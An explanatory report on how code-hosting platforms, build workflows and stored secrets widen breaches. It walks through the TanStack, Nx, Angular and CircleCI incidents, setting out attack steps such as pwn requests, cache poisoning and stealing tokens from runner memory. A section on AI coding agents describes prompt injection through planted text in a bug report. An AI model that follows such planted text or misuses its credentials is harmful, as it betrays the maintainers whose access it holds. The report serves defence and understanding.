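# Source-control platforms as targets: how repository access, build workflows and stored secrets widen a breach

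## How code hosting, build systems and credentials fit together

A source-control platform is an online service that stores software projects in repositories, each containing a project's files and their full history of changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best known; GitLab and Bitbucket are similar services. A company usually groups its repositories under an organisation, an account that owns them and controls who can use them. Developers use Git, a free version-control program, to save their work as commits, each a recorded set of changes. They keep unfinished work on a branch, a line of commits separate from the main one. GitHub calls the main line the default branch.

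Code-hosting platforms now also build, test and release software, a practice called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment). A workflow file in the repository specifies what the build system runs, when, and with which permissions. Releasing software requires logging in to other services, so the platform also stores passwords and keys for them. The code, the build instructions and the release credentials are all in one place, and people who can edit the code can often get the credentials. In the recent attacks on open-source software that GitHub has described, intruders often began by compromising a workflow, then stole its secrets and used them to publish malicious packages and get into other projects.

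### One change, from a laptop to the cloud

Suppose a developer fixes a date error in a small library that their company publishes for others and also uses in its own web service. The developer commits the fix on a laptop and pushes (uploads) it to a branch on GitHub. Pushing requires a credential tied to the developer's account. This may be an SSH key, a cryptographic key whose private half is stored in a file on the laptop, or a personal access token, a long string that lets a program act as the user within set limits. Neither credential proves to GitHub that the developer is the one using it.

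Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the default branch. This usually happens in a browser, where the credential is a session cookie received at login. A colleague reads the change, approves it in their own browser session, and merges it.

The pull request and the merge are both events, which start workflows. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes what happens next. GitHub sends the workflow's jobs to a runner, the machine that runs them, along with the credentials they need. The runner copies the code from the repository, fetches any actions (reusable steps, often by third parties) and other software the project depends on, and runs the steps. It reports back to GitHub, and may write to the repository or publish finished packages elsewhere. Every job gets a workflow token, which GitHub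 calls GITHUB_TOKEN, for acting on its own repository. That token is normally enough to test the date correction.

The release workflow that starts after the merge needs more access. It uploads the new version of the library to a package registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which other people's programs download it. In the older method, the maintainers create a publishing token at the registry and store it on GitHub as a secret, which the job then presents. In the newer method, trusted publishing, the registry accepts an identity token, which is a signed, short-lived statement from GitHub of which workflow is running, so the maintainers don't have to store a publishing token. GitHub lists npm, PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the registries that support trusted publishing. A last job deploys the web service to a cloud provider, using either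 a stored cloud key or an identity token that the provider exchanges for temporary access.

In this example, code from the developer's laptop reached a machine that may have held both a publishing token and a cloud key, although the developer never saw either.

The risk from a build job depends partly on who supplies the machine that runs it. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that are deleted after the job, so an intruder cannot stay on one. A self-hosted runner is a computer that the organisation supplies. It may stay in service for months, sit inside the company network and take jobs from many repositories. GitHub advises that organisations should "almost never" use self-hosted runners for public repositories, because any outsider who opens a pull request might take over the machine. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit security foundation, gives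 the same advice, and recommends that organisations that use them anyway destroy the runner's environment after every job. GitHub cautions that this may not be enough, because an ordinary self-hosted runner may take a second job before it is destroyed. It offers a "just-in-time" runner that takes one job at most. As of March 2026, GitHub's own runners allowed unrestricted outbound traffic, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its security plans for the year, so an intruder could send out a stolen secret by any route.

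### Code that a workflow borrows

A thirty-line workflow can run many thousands of lines of code written by strangers. It identifies each action by owner, name and version, and the version can be a tag or a commit hash. The action's owner can move a tag such as "v5" to a newer commit, so users get fixes without doing anything. A commit hash is a long number that Git calculates from the content, so it always refers to the same content.

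Attackers who take over an action's repository can move a tag to malicious code. Every workflow that names the tag will run that code the next time it starts, even though the workflow file hasn't changed. Fares and colleagues cite the action tj-actions/changed-files, which attackers altered in March 2025, compromising tens of thousands of workflows that had not pinned it to a hash. In March 2026, attackers moved the v5 tag of another action, xygeni-action, and gained remote control of the runners that used it.

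GitHub therefore recommends that workflows name actions by their full commit hashes. However, Dependabot, GitHub's service for keeping dependencies current, sends no alerts about vulnerable actions named this way. An action named by hash may also call other actions by tag, and the workflow's owner is unlikely to check for this. In March 2026, GitHub announced a plan to let a workflow file lock all its dependencies, including indirect ones, to hashes.

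Jobs can also reuse files from earlier runs through a build cache, which typically stores downloaded dependencies so that later runs go faster. Several workflows in a repository can share one cache, so an intruder in a minor workflow could plant files that a release workflow later loads, a technique called cache poisoning. Since June 2026, according to GitHub, workflows started by less trusted events can read the shared cache but cannot change it.

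### Names in the file, values in the job

A workflow file refers to a stored secret by name, as in `secrets.PUBLISH_KEY`, an example from GitHub's *Compromised runners*. GitHub keeps the value encrypted, apart from the repository's files, and passes it to the job at run time. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a job can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it.

Anyone who can read the workflow can see that a publishing key exists, but not the key itself. From the key's name and the lines around it, they can often work out which registry, cloud provider and internal systems the company uses. GitHub's permissions also separate the names of secrets from their values. Buildkite, a rival build service, asks for read-only access when it helps customers move from GitHub. According to Buildkite's *Read-only GitHub Actions, Variables, and Environments permissions*, this access shows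 its app the names of secrets and the rules protecting deployments, but not the secret values.

The names of secrets are still useful to an intruder. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, investigated a campaign it called GhostAction, in which attackers stole 3,325 secrets. They pushed a similar malicious workflow to one repository after another and adapted the list of secret names to each.

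GitHub warns that any user with write access "has read access to all secrets configured in your repository". GitHub's settings pages never display a stored value, but a user can get it through a workflow job. The user adds or edits a workflow on a branch so that it references the secret, then pushes the change. A push to a branch can start a workflow, so no colleague has to approve a merge first. The job receives the value and can send it anywhere.

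An attacker without write access can also obtain secrets by controlling code that the job runs, such as an action, a dependency or a test script. GitHub clears from the runner's memory any secrets that the workflow does not reference, but a determined attacker can harvest the workflow token and the secrets that are referenced, according to GitHub. GitHub's general security guide makes the broader claim that one compromised action would have access to every secret configured on the repository. The narrower account fits better with how the platform distributes secrets, because code inside a job can take the secrets the job has received, while a person who can edit the workflow can request the rest. GitHub masks secrets in the job's log only where it recognises the exact value, so an attacker can alter the value before printing it or send it over the network instead.

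Secrets can be stored for a repository, an organisation or an environment. A repository secret serves one repository. An organisation secret can serve several, and an administrator can make it available to all repositories, only private ones, or a chosen list. If the administrator chooses "all", anyone with write access to even the least important repository in the company can obtain the secret. An environment secret belongs to a named deployment target, such as "production", which can have required reviewers. A job that names that environment then waits without access to its secrets until a reviewer approves it.

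For the date correction, a thief with the developer's push credential could start a job that requests the production key, but the job would pause until somebody else reviewed and approved the request. The protection depends on how carefully that person checks the code, because any code in the job can take the key once the job is approved. According to GitHub, self-hosted runners weaken this protection because their jobs do not run in isolation. Administrators can also restrict an environment to certain branches. Since December 2025, GitHub has checked these rules for pull requests against the code reference that actually runs, rather than the contributor's own branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

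In 2026, GitHub worked on separating the ability to edit code from access to secrets. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators choose which people, apps and events can start workflows. The rules are now generally available, but an administrator has to set them up; by default, everyone with write access can still start a workflow. In July, GitHub (2026) began holding suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session, which a thief with only a stolen token cannot do. Private repositories do not have this protection. Under its March plans, which went further, GitHub would tie secrets to particular branches or workflows, so that a modified workflow would receive none, and would no longer let everyone with write access manage secrets.

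### How the tokens differ

How much a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on what it covers, how long it works and whose identity it carries.

| Credential | What it reaches | How long it lasts | Whose identity it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN) | The one repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends; at most 6 hours on GitHub's runners, 24 on self-hosted ones | An app that GitHub installs on the repository |
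| Personal access token, classic | Every repository the user can access, across organisations and the personal account | No required expiry | A user or service account |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | Chosen repositories, with chosen permissions | Up to 366 days under the default policy for organisations | A user or service account |
| App installation token | Repositories on which the app is installed, within the app's own permissions | 1 hour | The app |
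| Identity token (OIDC) | Whatever an outside service grants to the workflow that it names | Short-lived | The workflow run |

The workflow token is the most restricted of the tokens that work on GitHub itself. GitHub creates a new one for each job, and a push made with it does not normally trigger further workflows. The token is short-lived, but a thief can have a program ready to use it within a fraction of a second. Administrators can limit the damage by making the token read-only by default and granting write access only to the few jobs that need it.

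A classic personal access token reaches much further than the workflow token. GitHub cautions that it covers all the repositories in every organisation that its owner can access, and GitHub does not require it to expire. Developers have often stored such tokens as secrets because the workflow token cannot reach a second repository. GitHub advises never doing this, because everyone with write access to the repository that stores the token gains, through its workflows, the access of the token's owner. A credential's reach therefore includes that of any other credentials it unlocks. If the token's owner is an administrator, or a service account that runs automation for the whole company, an attacker who can write to that one repository can gain access to hundreds.

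App installation tokens avoid some of this. An app does not depend on one employee's account, and its tokens expire after an hour. According to GitHub, a token can never have permissions that the app lacks. But a program obtains these tokens with the app's private key, which does not expire when they do. If a workflow stores the key as a secret, anyone who steals it can keep making new tokens.

Identity tokens leave no stored password to steal. The outside service sets a rule for which tokens it accepts, and GitHub says the rule can check the organisation, repository, workflow and user. A loose rule can accept tokens from workflows that should not have access. Until recently even a careful rule had a gap, because tokens identified repositories by name alone. If an organisation gave up its name and somebody else registered it, the new owner could obtain tokens that matched the old rule. GitHub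 (2026) announced that tokens for repositories created after 18 June 2026 would also include permanent identification numbers. None of these measures stops an intruder whose code runs inside the trusted workflow, because that code can request a genuine token.

### Pull requests from strangers

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. Anyone can fork a public repository, change the copy and open a pull request, and open-source projects depend on such contributions. They create a problem for the build system because, on the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file as it would stand after the proposed merge, and the contributor may have rewritten that file. For pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the job therefore gets only a read-only workflow token and no other secrets, and may have to wait for approval.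 The contributor can still run any code on a rented runner, but there is little there to steal.

Some jobs need permission to write, for example to label a pull request or post a test result that others can trust. GitHub provides a second trigger for these jobs, `pull_request_target`. It responds to the same events but takes the workflow file from the default branch, which outsiders cannot change. GitHub therefore gives the job access to secrets and a token that can write. By default, the job runs none of the fork's code.

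Testing a fork's code becomes risky when the job needs a secret, for example to download something from a private registry. If the maintainer switches to `pull_request_target` and tells the job to fetch the proposed code and run the tests, the stranger's build script runs with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Fares and colleagues describe one from August 2024 at the Azure Karpenter Provider project, where a privileged workflow ran code from an untrusted fork and attackers took its credentials. Fetching the code is harmless until something runs it, but a maintainer can run it unintentionally, since installing a project's dependencies may execute scripts included in the project.

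GitHub has restricted the `pull_request_target` trigger in stages. Until December 2025, an attacker could exploit a workflow flaw that maintainers had fixed on the default branch by opening a pull request against an old branch that still contained it. GitHub now always uses the workflow from the default branch. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that does not fetch a fork's pull-request code under this trigger unless the maintainer turns the protection off. The protection does not cover code that a job fetches with other commands, or workflows that start from a comment on an issue. GitHub also set 2 December 2026 as the date for blocking the trigger by default in public repositories whose owners had not set their own rule.

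### What else is in a repository

Credentials are the quickest way from a repository to other systems, but an intruder with only read access can still learn a great deal. Many companies keep infrastructure definitions, which are files that a program uses to set up servers, networks and access rules, in their repositories. Configuration files contain the addresses of internal services. Bug reports and test data may include excerpts from customers' support requests that an engineer pasted in to reproduce a fault.

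Developers also put credentials into repository files by mistake. Deleting a credential from the current version leaves it in the history, and everyone who copies the repository copies the history too. It keeps working until someone revokes it at the service that issued it. The first threat in GitHub's threat model for repositories is an attacker who searches public repositories for valid passwords, tokens and keys. GitHub recommends scanning for these credentials and blocking any push that contains one before it enters the history. Someone who steals private code can search it for credentials at leisure.

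### AI coding agents hold the same credentials

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and change code. Like a developer, it needs credentials to do this. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's account and can use any keys and logins it finds there, unless the developer restricts it. An agent in a workflow runs on a runner and uses a workflow token or an app token.

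Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the guide for the version of its Claude Code agent that runs in workflows, lists the accompanying app's permissions. The agent used three, for repository contents, pull requests and issues. The app also requested access to discussions, actions, checks and workflows for features that Anthropic had not yet built. Under least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, the app would not get that extra access until the features exist. By default, only users with write access can start the agent. GitHub has moved towards narrower access for its own agent, Copilot. Copilot's command-line version can now run in a workflow with the built-in workflow token, so users no longer have to create and store a personal access token.

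Unlike other software with a token, an agent can take instructions from what it reads. For example, if a project's maintainers have an agent summarise new bug reports every morning, a stranger could end a report with a line asking any AI that reads it to write its summary as a limerick, and the maintainers might get a limerick. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The model receives the maintainers' request and the stranger's report as one run of text, with no reliable sign of which instructions to follow. A limerick is harmless, but if the agent's token can read private repositories or change code, the stranger may be able to get the agent to misuse that access too.

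Build scripts have long had a simpler form of the problem. If a workflow inserts a pull request's title directly into a command, a stranger can write a title that the runner executes. GitHub recommends passing the title to the script as separate data, which the shell will not execute. Nobody has yet found an equally strict way to separate data from instructions in language models.

### Other hosts, and the platform as a shared point of failure

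Most of this also applies to other hosts, under different names. On GitLab, pull requests are merge requests, workflows are pipelines, and secrets are CI/CD variables, which can belong to a project or a group. Each GitLab job also gets its own short-lived token and can request identity tokens, and an administrator can restrict a variable to protected branches. CircleCI, a separate build service that works on code from GitHub and Bitbucket, lets projects share secrets through "contexts" and supports identity tokens and customers' own runners. According to GitHub, npm has accepted CircleCI for trusted publishing since April 2026.

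A hosted build service stores its customers' secrets, so a breach of the service can expose them even if customers follow every rule about tokens. This happened at CircleCI. On 16 December 2022 malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie for a session that the engineer had already authenticated with a second factor, so the intruder did not need to pass that check. The engineer could create access tokens for production systems as part of the job, and by 22 December the intruder had used that privilege to copy customers' environment variables, tokens and keys from CircleCI's databases. The data was encrypted, but the intruder also extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

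CircleCI learned of the breach from a customer, who reported suspicious activity on GitHub on 29 December. On 4 January 2023 it told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. By the time CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to other systems, though it said it could not know whether anyone had used the stolen keys elsewhere. The repair took much longer than the theft. The UK Ministry of Justice, one of the affected customers, logged 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about four weeks, in its report *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023).

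In March 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in GitHub itself (CVE-2026-3854) that could be exploited without a stolen credential. According to GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline*, any user who could push to a repository, including one they had just created, could run commands on the GitHub server that handled the push. Git lets users attach short optional texts to a push. GitHub copied these into a message between its internal services without checking for the character that separated the message's fields. A user could therefore add extra fields, which the next service trusted, and use them to switch off the sandbox meant to contain the operation. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution With a Single Git Push*, reported that millions of repositories were exposed. Wiz's *Securing GitHub* describes the flaw as one of the first critical vulnerabilities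 found with AI in closed-source software.

GitHub received the report on 4 March, reproduced the flaw within 40 minutes and fixed github.com in less than two hours. The attack made GitHub's servers run code that never runs on github.com in normal operation. The logs showed that code running only during Wiz's tests, so GitHub could establish that nobody else had exploited the flaw. An older deployment method had correctly left the code out, but the exclusion was lost when GitHub changed the method. Companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition for a customer's own machines, had to install the fix themselves and search their own logs.

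## TanStack, May 2026: from a pull request to a trusted publishing identity

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that people download the affected packages millions of times a week.

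The attacker had no rights in TanStack's repositories and never held one of its npm tokens. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), by Tanner Linsley, traces the attack to three weaknesses, all of which it needed: a workflow that ran a stranger's code in a trusted context, a build cache it shared with the release workflow, and an identity token that malicious code could take from the release runner's memory. The public vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), gives the same account and describes each weakness as a known type. On 27 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the entry to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

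The malicious packages contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When someone installed one, the worm collected cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens and SSH keys from the computer. It then published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds. Grafana Labs was also a victim, and the damage there stayed within its GitHub environment, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

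### A stranger's build in a trusted context

TanStack's Router repository had a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect the size of the finished library, then posted the result as a comment. Posting a comment requires write access, so the workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger. The workflow's author knew this was risky and split the work into two jobs, one of which built the contributor's code with a read-only token. The other ran only TanStack's own code and posted the comment.

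The attacker forked the repository on 10 May and named the fork "configuration", which kept it out of searches for forks of Router. At 10:49 the next morning they opened a pull request, claiming that it simplified part of the build. The project's ordinary tests used the `pull_request` trigger, so GitHub held them for a maintainer's approval, which was never given. The size measurement used `pull_request_target`, which skips that approval, so it started immediately. At 11:11 the attacker added a malicious script of about 30,000 lines to the pull request, and the measurement job ran it as part of the build.

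Until then, the attacker could do only what anyone with a GitHub account can do. Now their code was running in the context of TanStack's repository, but the job's token could only read code that was already public, and the job had no publishing credential to steal.

TanStack could have prevented this by building the contributor's code under `pull_request`. The run would then have waited for approval, and the main branch could not have used anything the run saved to the cache. But such a job cannot post the comment, as SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* points out, so TanStack had to restructure that part.

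In June 2026, GitHub added a protection to its checkout action that blocks the way TanStack's workflow fetched the code. GitHub extended it to older versions of the action on 20 July, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Workflows that name an exact version or a commit hash did not receive it automatically, and TanStack's workflow had named version 6.0.2. Pinning an action keeps out an attacker's changes but also delays security fixes until someone updates the pin.

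### The cache between two workflows

The measurement job and the release job used the same setup step, which restored the repository's cache of dependencies. GitHub looks up a cache entry by its key, which TanStack's workflows calculated from the operating system and the file listing each dependency's exact version. Both were public, so the attacker could work out the key the next release would use. The malicious script altered the stored dependencies, and at 11:29 a 1.1 GB cache entry appeared under that key.

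Two minutes later the attacker replaced the pull request's contents with the current main branch, so it showed no changed files. The attacker then closed the pull request and deleted its branch, but the poisoned cache entry remained.

The job's read-only setting did not prevent this because it restricted only the workflow token. Runners save caches with a separate internal credential, which the permissions in a workflow file do not affect. GitHub separates caches by branch, so the main branch cannot read a cache saved by an ordinary pull request from a fork. However, a `pull_request_target` job runs in the context of the default branch, and at that time it could write to the cache that releases used. The security researcher Adnan Khan had documented this kind of attack in 2024.

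At 19:15, almost eight hours after the attacker closed the pull request, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix from another contributor. The merge started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned dependencies and ran the attacker's code. *TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) reports that the measurement job could read the repository's contents, while the release job could change them, write to pull requests and request identity tokens.

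The attack would have failed at this point if the release job had not restored a shared cache, though releases would have been slower.

Removing the caching step from the measurement job would not have been a reliable fix as long as strangers' code could still run under this trigger. TanStack says that step saved the poisoned files in the normal way when the job ended, but Carta says the attacker's script took the runner's cache credential and wrote the entry itself. Khan had already used the second method in December 2025 to poison a cache from a job with no caching step.

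GitHub closed this route on 26 June 2026, six weeks after the attack, by making shared caches read-only for some jobs. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), the rule covers any job that an outsider can trigger and that runs in the context of the default branch. If such a job tries to save to the cache, it logs a warning and continues. Jobs started by pushes, schedules or manual requests can still write to the cache. GitHub has since added a setting that limits cache access for individual workflows or jobs.

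An attacker who can influence what a trusted job saves can still poison the cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. GitHub's announcement does not mention the self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server, so companies that use it need to check whether they have the restriction. Investigators have little evidence because GitHub's audit log records when someone deletes a cache entry through its API but not when a job creates one, and the list of entries does not show which run created each one.

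### An identity token in place of a password

TanStack used trusted publishing and had set npm to accept identity tokens from the release workflow on Router's main branch. One job installed the dependencies, ran the tests and published the packages, and it had permission to request identity tokens throughout.

The attacker's code found the identity token in the runner's memory and sent it to npm. According to Kurmi, the worm exchanges an identity token for a separate publishing token for each package. GitHub skipped TanStack's own publishing step because the tests had failed. The first malicious packages reached npm eight seconds before the run ended in failure. A second merge had started another release run, which restored the same cache and published the second set six seconds before it failed too.

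At the start of this step, the attacker's code could change TanStack's source code but could not publish packages. The workflow's identity token let it publish new versions of every package that npm allowed this workflow to release. It did not need a password because npm checked which workflow had sent the request, and the request came from TanStack's release workflow. SafeDep attributes the publishing to a GitHub token stolen from the same job, but TanStack and the CVE record both attribute it to the workflow's identity token.

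The memory-reading script was a word-for-word copy of one used in the tj-actions attack of March 2025, and it kept the comment crediting its source.

TanStack could have limited the damage by letting only a separate publishing job request identity tokens and by not sharing a cache with that job. VentureBeat, a technology news site, recommends both measures together. It adds that a stricter npm rule about which workflow or branch may publish would not have helped, because the malicious code was already running in the approved workflow.

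In this attack, a separate publishing job that waited for the tests to pass would never have started. A more careful attacker could have kept the tests passing and altered the finished files before they reached that job. Separating the jobs protects the token, but the publishing job also needs files that the attacker could not have changed. TanStack also identified the lack of review for individual releases as a gap in trusted publishing. Once a project has set it up, any code in the approved workflow can obtain the right to publish.

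### What provenance records

npm can attach provenance to a package, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built it. Sigstore, a public signing service, issues the signing certificate in exchange for an identity token. Because the attacker had a genuine identity token, they could also get a genuine signature. The provenance for the malicious packages correctly named the Router repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a runner hosted by GitHub. Kurmi describes this as the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid provenance.

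Several reports, including Kurmi's, said the packages had provenance at Build Level 3 of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project says npm's provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent one build from tampering with another's cache, and to keep signing credentials out of reach of the code being built. A service that met Level 3 would have blocked the cache poisoning, but the measurement job would still have run the stranger's code, because SLSA does not assess how projects configure their workflow triggers.

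Trusted publishing lets npm identify the workflow trying to publish a package, and provenance lets users identify the workflow that built it. Neither shows that the workflow ran only the code the maintainers intended. In TanStack's case, a user who checked that the packages came from the right repository and workflow would have found nothing wrong.

Both measures still make other attacks harder. Someone who registers an imitation of a company's package cannot produce provenance from the company's repository, so users who check provenance can reject the imitation. Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token that a thief could copy from a laptop or a build job and use later. It is the first of three steps GitHub recommends to npm maintainers, according to Datadog Security Labs. After a compromise, provenance identifies the workflow run that produced the package, so investigators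 can go straight to that run's logs.

SLSA suggests further checks for attacks from inside a build. Both TanStack runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard provenance-checking tools do not check whether a run succeeded. Independent groups can also rebuild a package from source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same files, a poisoned version will differ from the clean rebuild.

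### Nx, August 2025: a similar opening and a stored token

An earlier attack on Nx, an open-source tool for building and testing software, shows the risk of publishing with a stored token. Nx has about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which remained on npm for four hours. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* describes the attack and the company's response.

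The attackers again started with a pull request and a `pull_request_target` workflow. The workflow checked pull request titles and inserted each one directly into a command, so the attackers put their code in a title.

That code received a workflow token that could write to the repository. GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones, and Nx's repository still had the old setting. The attackers used the token to create a branch in which they replaced one of the project's build scripts with a malicious one. Nx had set up its publishing workflow so that people and programs could start it on request, and the attackers started it on that branch. The workflow passed the stored npm token to the malicious script, which sent it to the attackers.

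The Nx attackers could then publish from any computer until someone revoked the token. The TanStack attacker had no such token and could publish only while a release job was running, so they had to wait for a maintainer to merge something. But TanStack's poisoned cache entry remained after both runs ended, and until TanStack deleted it, another release could have given the attacker a new identity token.

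The malicious Nx packages had no provenance, so the Nx team knew they had not come from its build system. This helped the investigation but did not protect users, because npm let people install packages without provenance. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, so that warning sign was missing. Trusted publishing had removed the stored token, so the attacker had to work inside the release workflow, and packages published from there looked more authentic than those published with a stolen token.

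After the attack, Nx adopted trusted publishing and required a person to approve every release with a second authentication factor. The approval step covers the gap that TanStack later identified, but the approver still has to notice if something is wrong. Nx also began requiring approval for every workflow run from outside contributors, including those who had contributed before.

### Angular: from a test workflow to the main repository

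The Nx and TanStack attackers each started in the repository that published the packages. In December 2025, Adnan Khan found a possible route into Angular, Google's web framework, from a less important repository. His *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026) describes a workflow in Angular's repository of shared development tools that printed information about each pull request for testing. It inserted the contributor's branch name directly into a command, the same flaw as in Nx's workflow, but it had a read-only token and used no secrets.

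Khan used the repository's cache to reach a more powerful job. Since November 2025, GitHub has removed old cache entries as soon as a repository exceeds its storage limit, which is normally 10 GB. Khan filled the cache with junk data until GitHub removed the legitimate entries, then replaced them with altered ones. The next day, a scheduled job that updated Angular's dependencies restored the altered files and sent Khan its secret, a personal access token for an account called angular-robot.

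The token allowed changes to angular-robot's own fork, from which the robot proposed updates to Angular's dependencies, but not to code in the main Angular repository. Angular normally cancelled earlier approvals when someone changed a pull request, but it made an exception for the robot. An attacker with the token could therefore wait for maintainers to approve one of the robot's updates, then alter it before they merged it.

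Khan proposed altering an update to one of Angular's build actions. Angular identified its actions by commit hash, but GitHub also accepts the hash of a commit that exists only in a fork of the action's repository. An attacker could commit malicious code to a fork and substitute that commit's hash in the update, and a maintainer would be unlikely to check the long string of characters. The TanStack attacker used the same GitHub feature to store part of the worm in a fork and link to it through an address that appeared to belong to TanStack.

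Once merged, the malicious action could steal the private key of an app with administrative rights over the main Angular repository. The attacker could use the key to turn off the repository's protections and add code to the main branch.

Khan carried out the attack as far as stealing the robot's token. The later steps were a plan based on Angular's public configuration and the robot's behavior, and they depended on a maintainer merging the altered update. Google found the plan convincing enough to classify it as a supply-chain compromise and awarded Khan $31,337. Google had disabled the faulty workflow the day after receiving the report.

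### How TanStack detected and contained the attack

TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders. It credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity with the discovery. At about 19:50 another researcher, known as carlini, alerted npm and opened a public report on GitHub with a technical analysis and a list of 14 affected packages. TanStack says this was about 20 minutes after publication, although its own timeline puts the first malicious packages half an hour before the report.

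The worm was also easier to find because it broke TanStack's tests. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run and produced packages that looked less suspicious. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The maintainers began responding at about 20:00. Ten minutes later, one of them removed everyone else's permission to push code, in case the worm had infected a colleague's computer. By about 21:00 the team had checked all 295 TanStack packages, confirmed that 42 were affected, and started deprecating the malicious versions, which warns users but does not stop them from installing a package. npm would not let TanStack withdraw most of the versions itself, because other packages depended on them. The team had to ask npm's security staff to remove the files, which left the malicious versions available for hours longer. TanStack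 advised anyone who had installed one that day to replace every credential that the computer could reach.

At 21:30 the team traced the attack to the size-measurement workflow and deleted the caches of all TanStack repositories. That evening it moved the workflow to the `pull_request` trigger, and the next morning it turned off caching in the shared setup step.

The weakness had been visible in TanStack's public workflow files for weeks. Carta reports that Depi, a scanner from the security company Lupin & Holmes, found the whole attack path on 16 April and alerted Lupin & Holmes's customers. TanStack acknowledged that it had never audited its `pull_request_target` workflows, although the danger was well known, and that it had no alerts for its own releases.

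Masiero's *After cyberattacks* describes the changes that followed. TanStack stopped using `pull_request_target`, pinned all its actions to commit hashes, and ended two-factor authentication by text message. It planned to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow settings and to let only core maintainers change workflow files. It also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but the team disagreed because many of its maintainers had started out as strangers sending pull requests.

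## GitHub and OpenAI, May 2026: from employee devices to internal repositories

The malicious TanStack packages also infected developers' computers, including one belonging to a contributor to Nx, the build tool that attackers had compromised the previous August. A week later, an attacker used that person's access to publish a malicious version of Nx's extension for a popular code editor. A GitHub employee's computer ran the extension, and the attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The TanStack packages also infected two computers at OpenAI and exposed repositories that contained the signing certificates for its apps.

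### One install on a contributor's computer

At 20:43 UTC on 11 May 2026, the Nx contributor installed the dependencies of a project outside the Nx organisation. One of them was a TanStack package whose malicious version had been on npm for 77 minutes. According to Nx's postmortem, by Jack Hsu, the package downloaded a program that searched the computer for credentials. The program found the token that `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, uses to act as the logged-in user. Within 74 seconds the malware was using that token on GitHub.

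The attacker first pushed a commit that added a workflow for stealing the secrets shared across the Nx organisation. They used a false author address to make the commit look like the work of a trusted bot. The attacker then deleted workflow runs named "CodeQL Analysis" in several repositories. CodeQL is GitHub's security scanner, and Nx thinks the attacker chose the name to make the workflow look legitimate. Nx does not say whether the workflow obtained any secrets.

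News of the TanStack attack reached Nx that night, but Nx found nothing wrong in its own repositories because the infected install had happened in someone else's repository. Someone used the stolen token again late on 15 May, this time with different software. Nx suggests that the token may have been sold or that a second person was using it. The last use of the token in Nx's logs was just after midnight on 16 May, about four days and three hours after the theft, although the postmortem gives the interval as five days and four hours.

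### A poisoned editor extension

Nx Console is an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, and for related editors such as Cursor. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker uploaded a malicious version, 18.95.0, to Microsoft's extension marketplace under the contributor's identity. It passed Microsoft's automated checks, which include a basic malware scan. Three minutes later it was also available on Open VSX, a separate marketplace.

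Nx has not explained exactly how the attacker got from a GitHub token to an upload on Microsoft's marketplace. StepSecurity, the company that discovered the TanStack attack, says the contributor's account had access, directly or indirectly, to the publishing credential.

The malicious version looked and worked like the real one. When the editor started, the extension downloaded a hidden program from a commit the attacker had planted in Nx's official repository. The attacker disguised this step as routine setup for MCP, a protocol that connects AI tools to other software, according to Nir Zadok of OX Security (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The program collected the same kinds of keys and tokens as the TanStack worm, along with the contents of any open session in the command-line tool of 1Password, a password manager. It also installed a backdoor, so uninstalling the extension did not make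 the computer safe.

Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload. An Nx maintainer who was not expecting a release read one of these emails at 12:36 and withdrew the extension 11 minutes later, after it had been available there for about 18 minutes. Open VSX sends no such email, and the maintainer didn't think to check it until afterwards, so the malicious version stayed there for 36 minutes.

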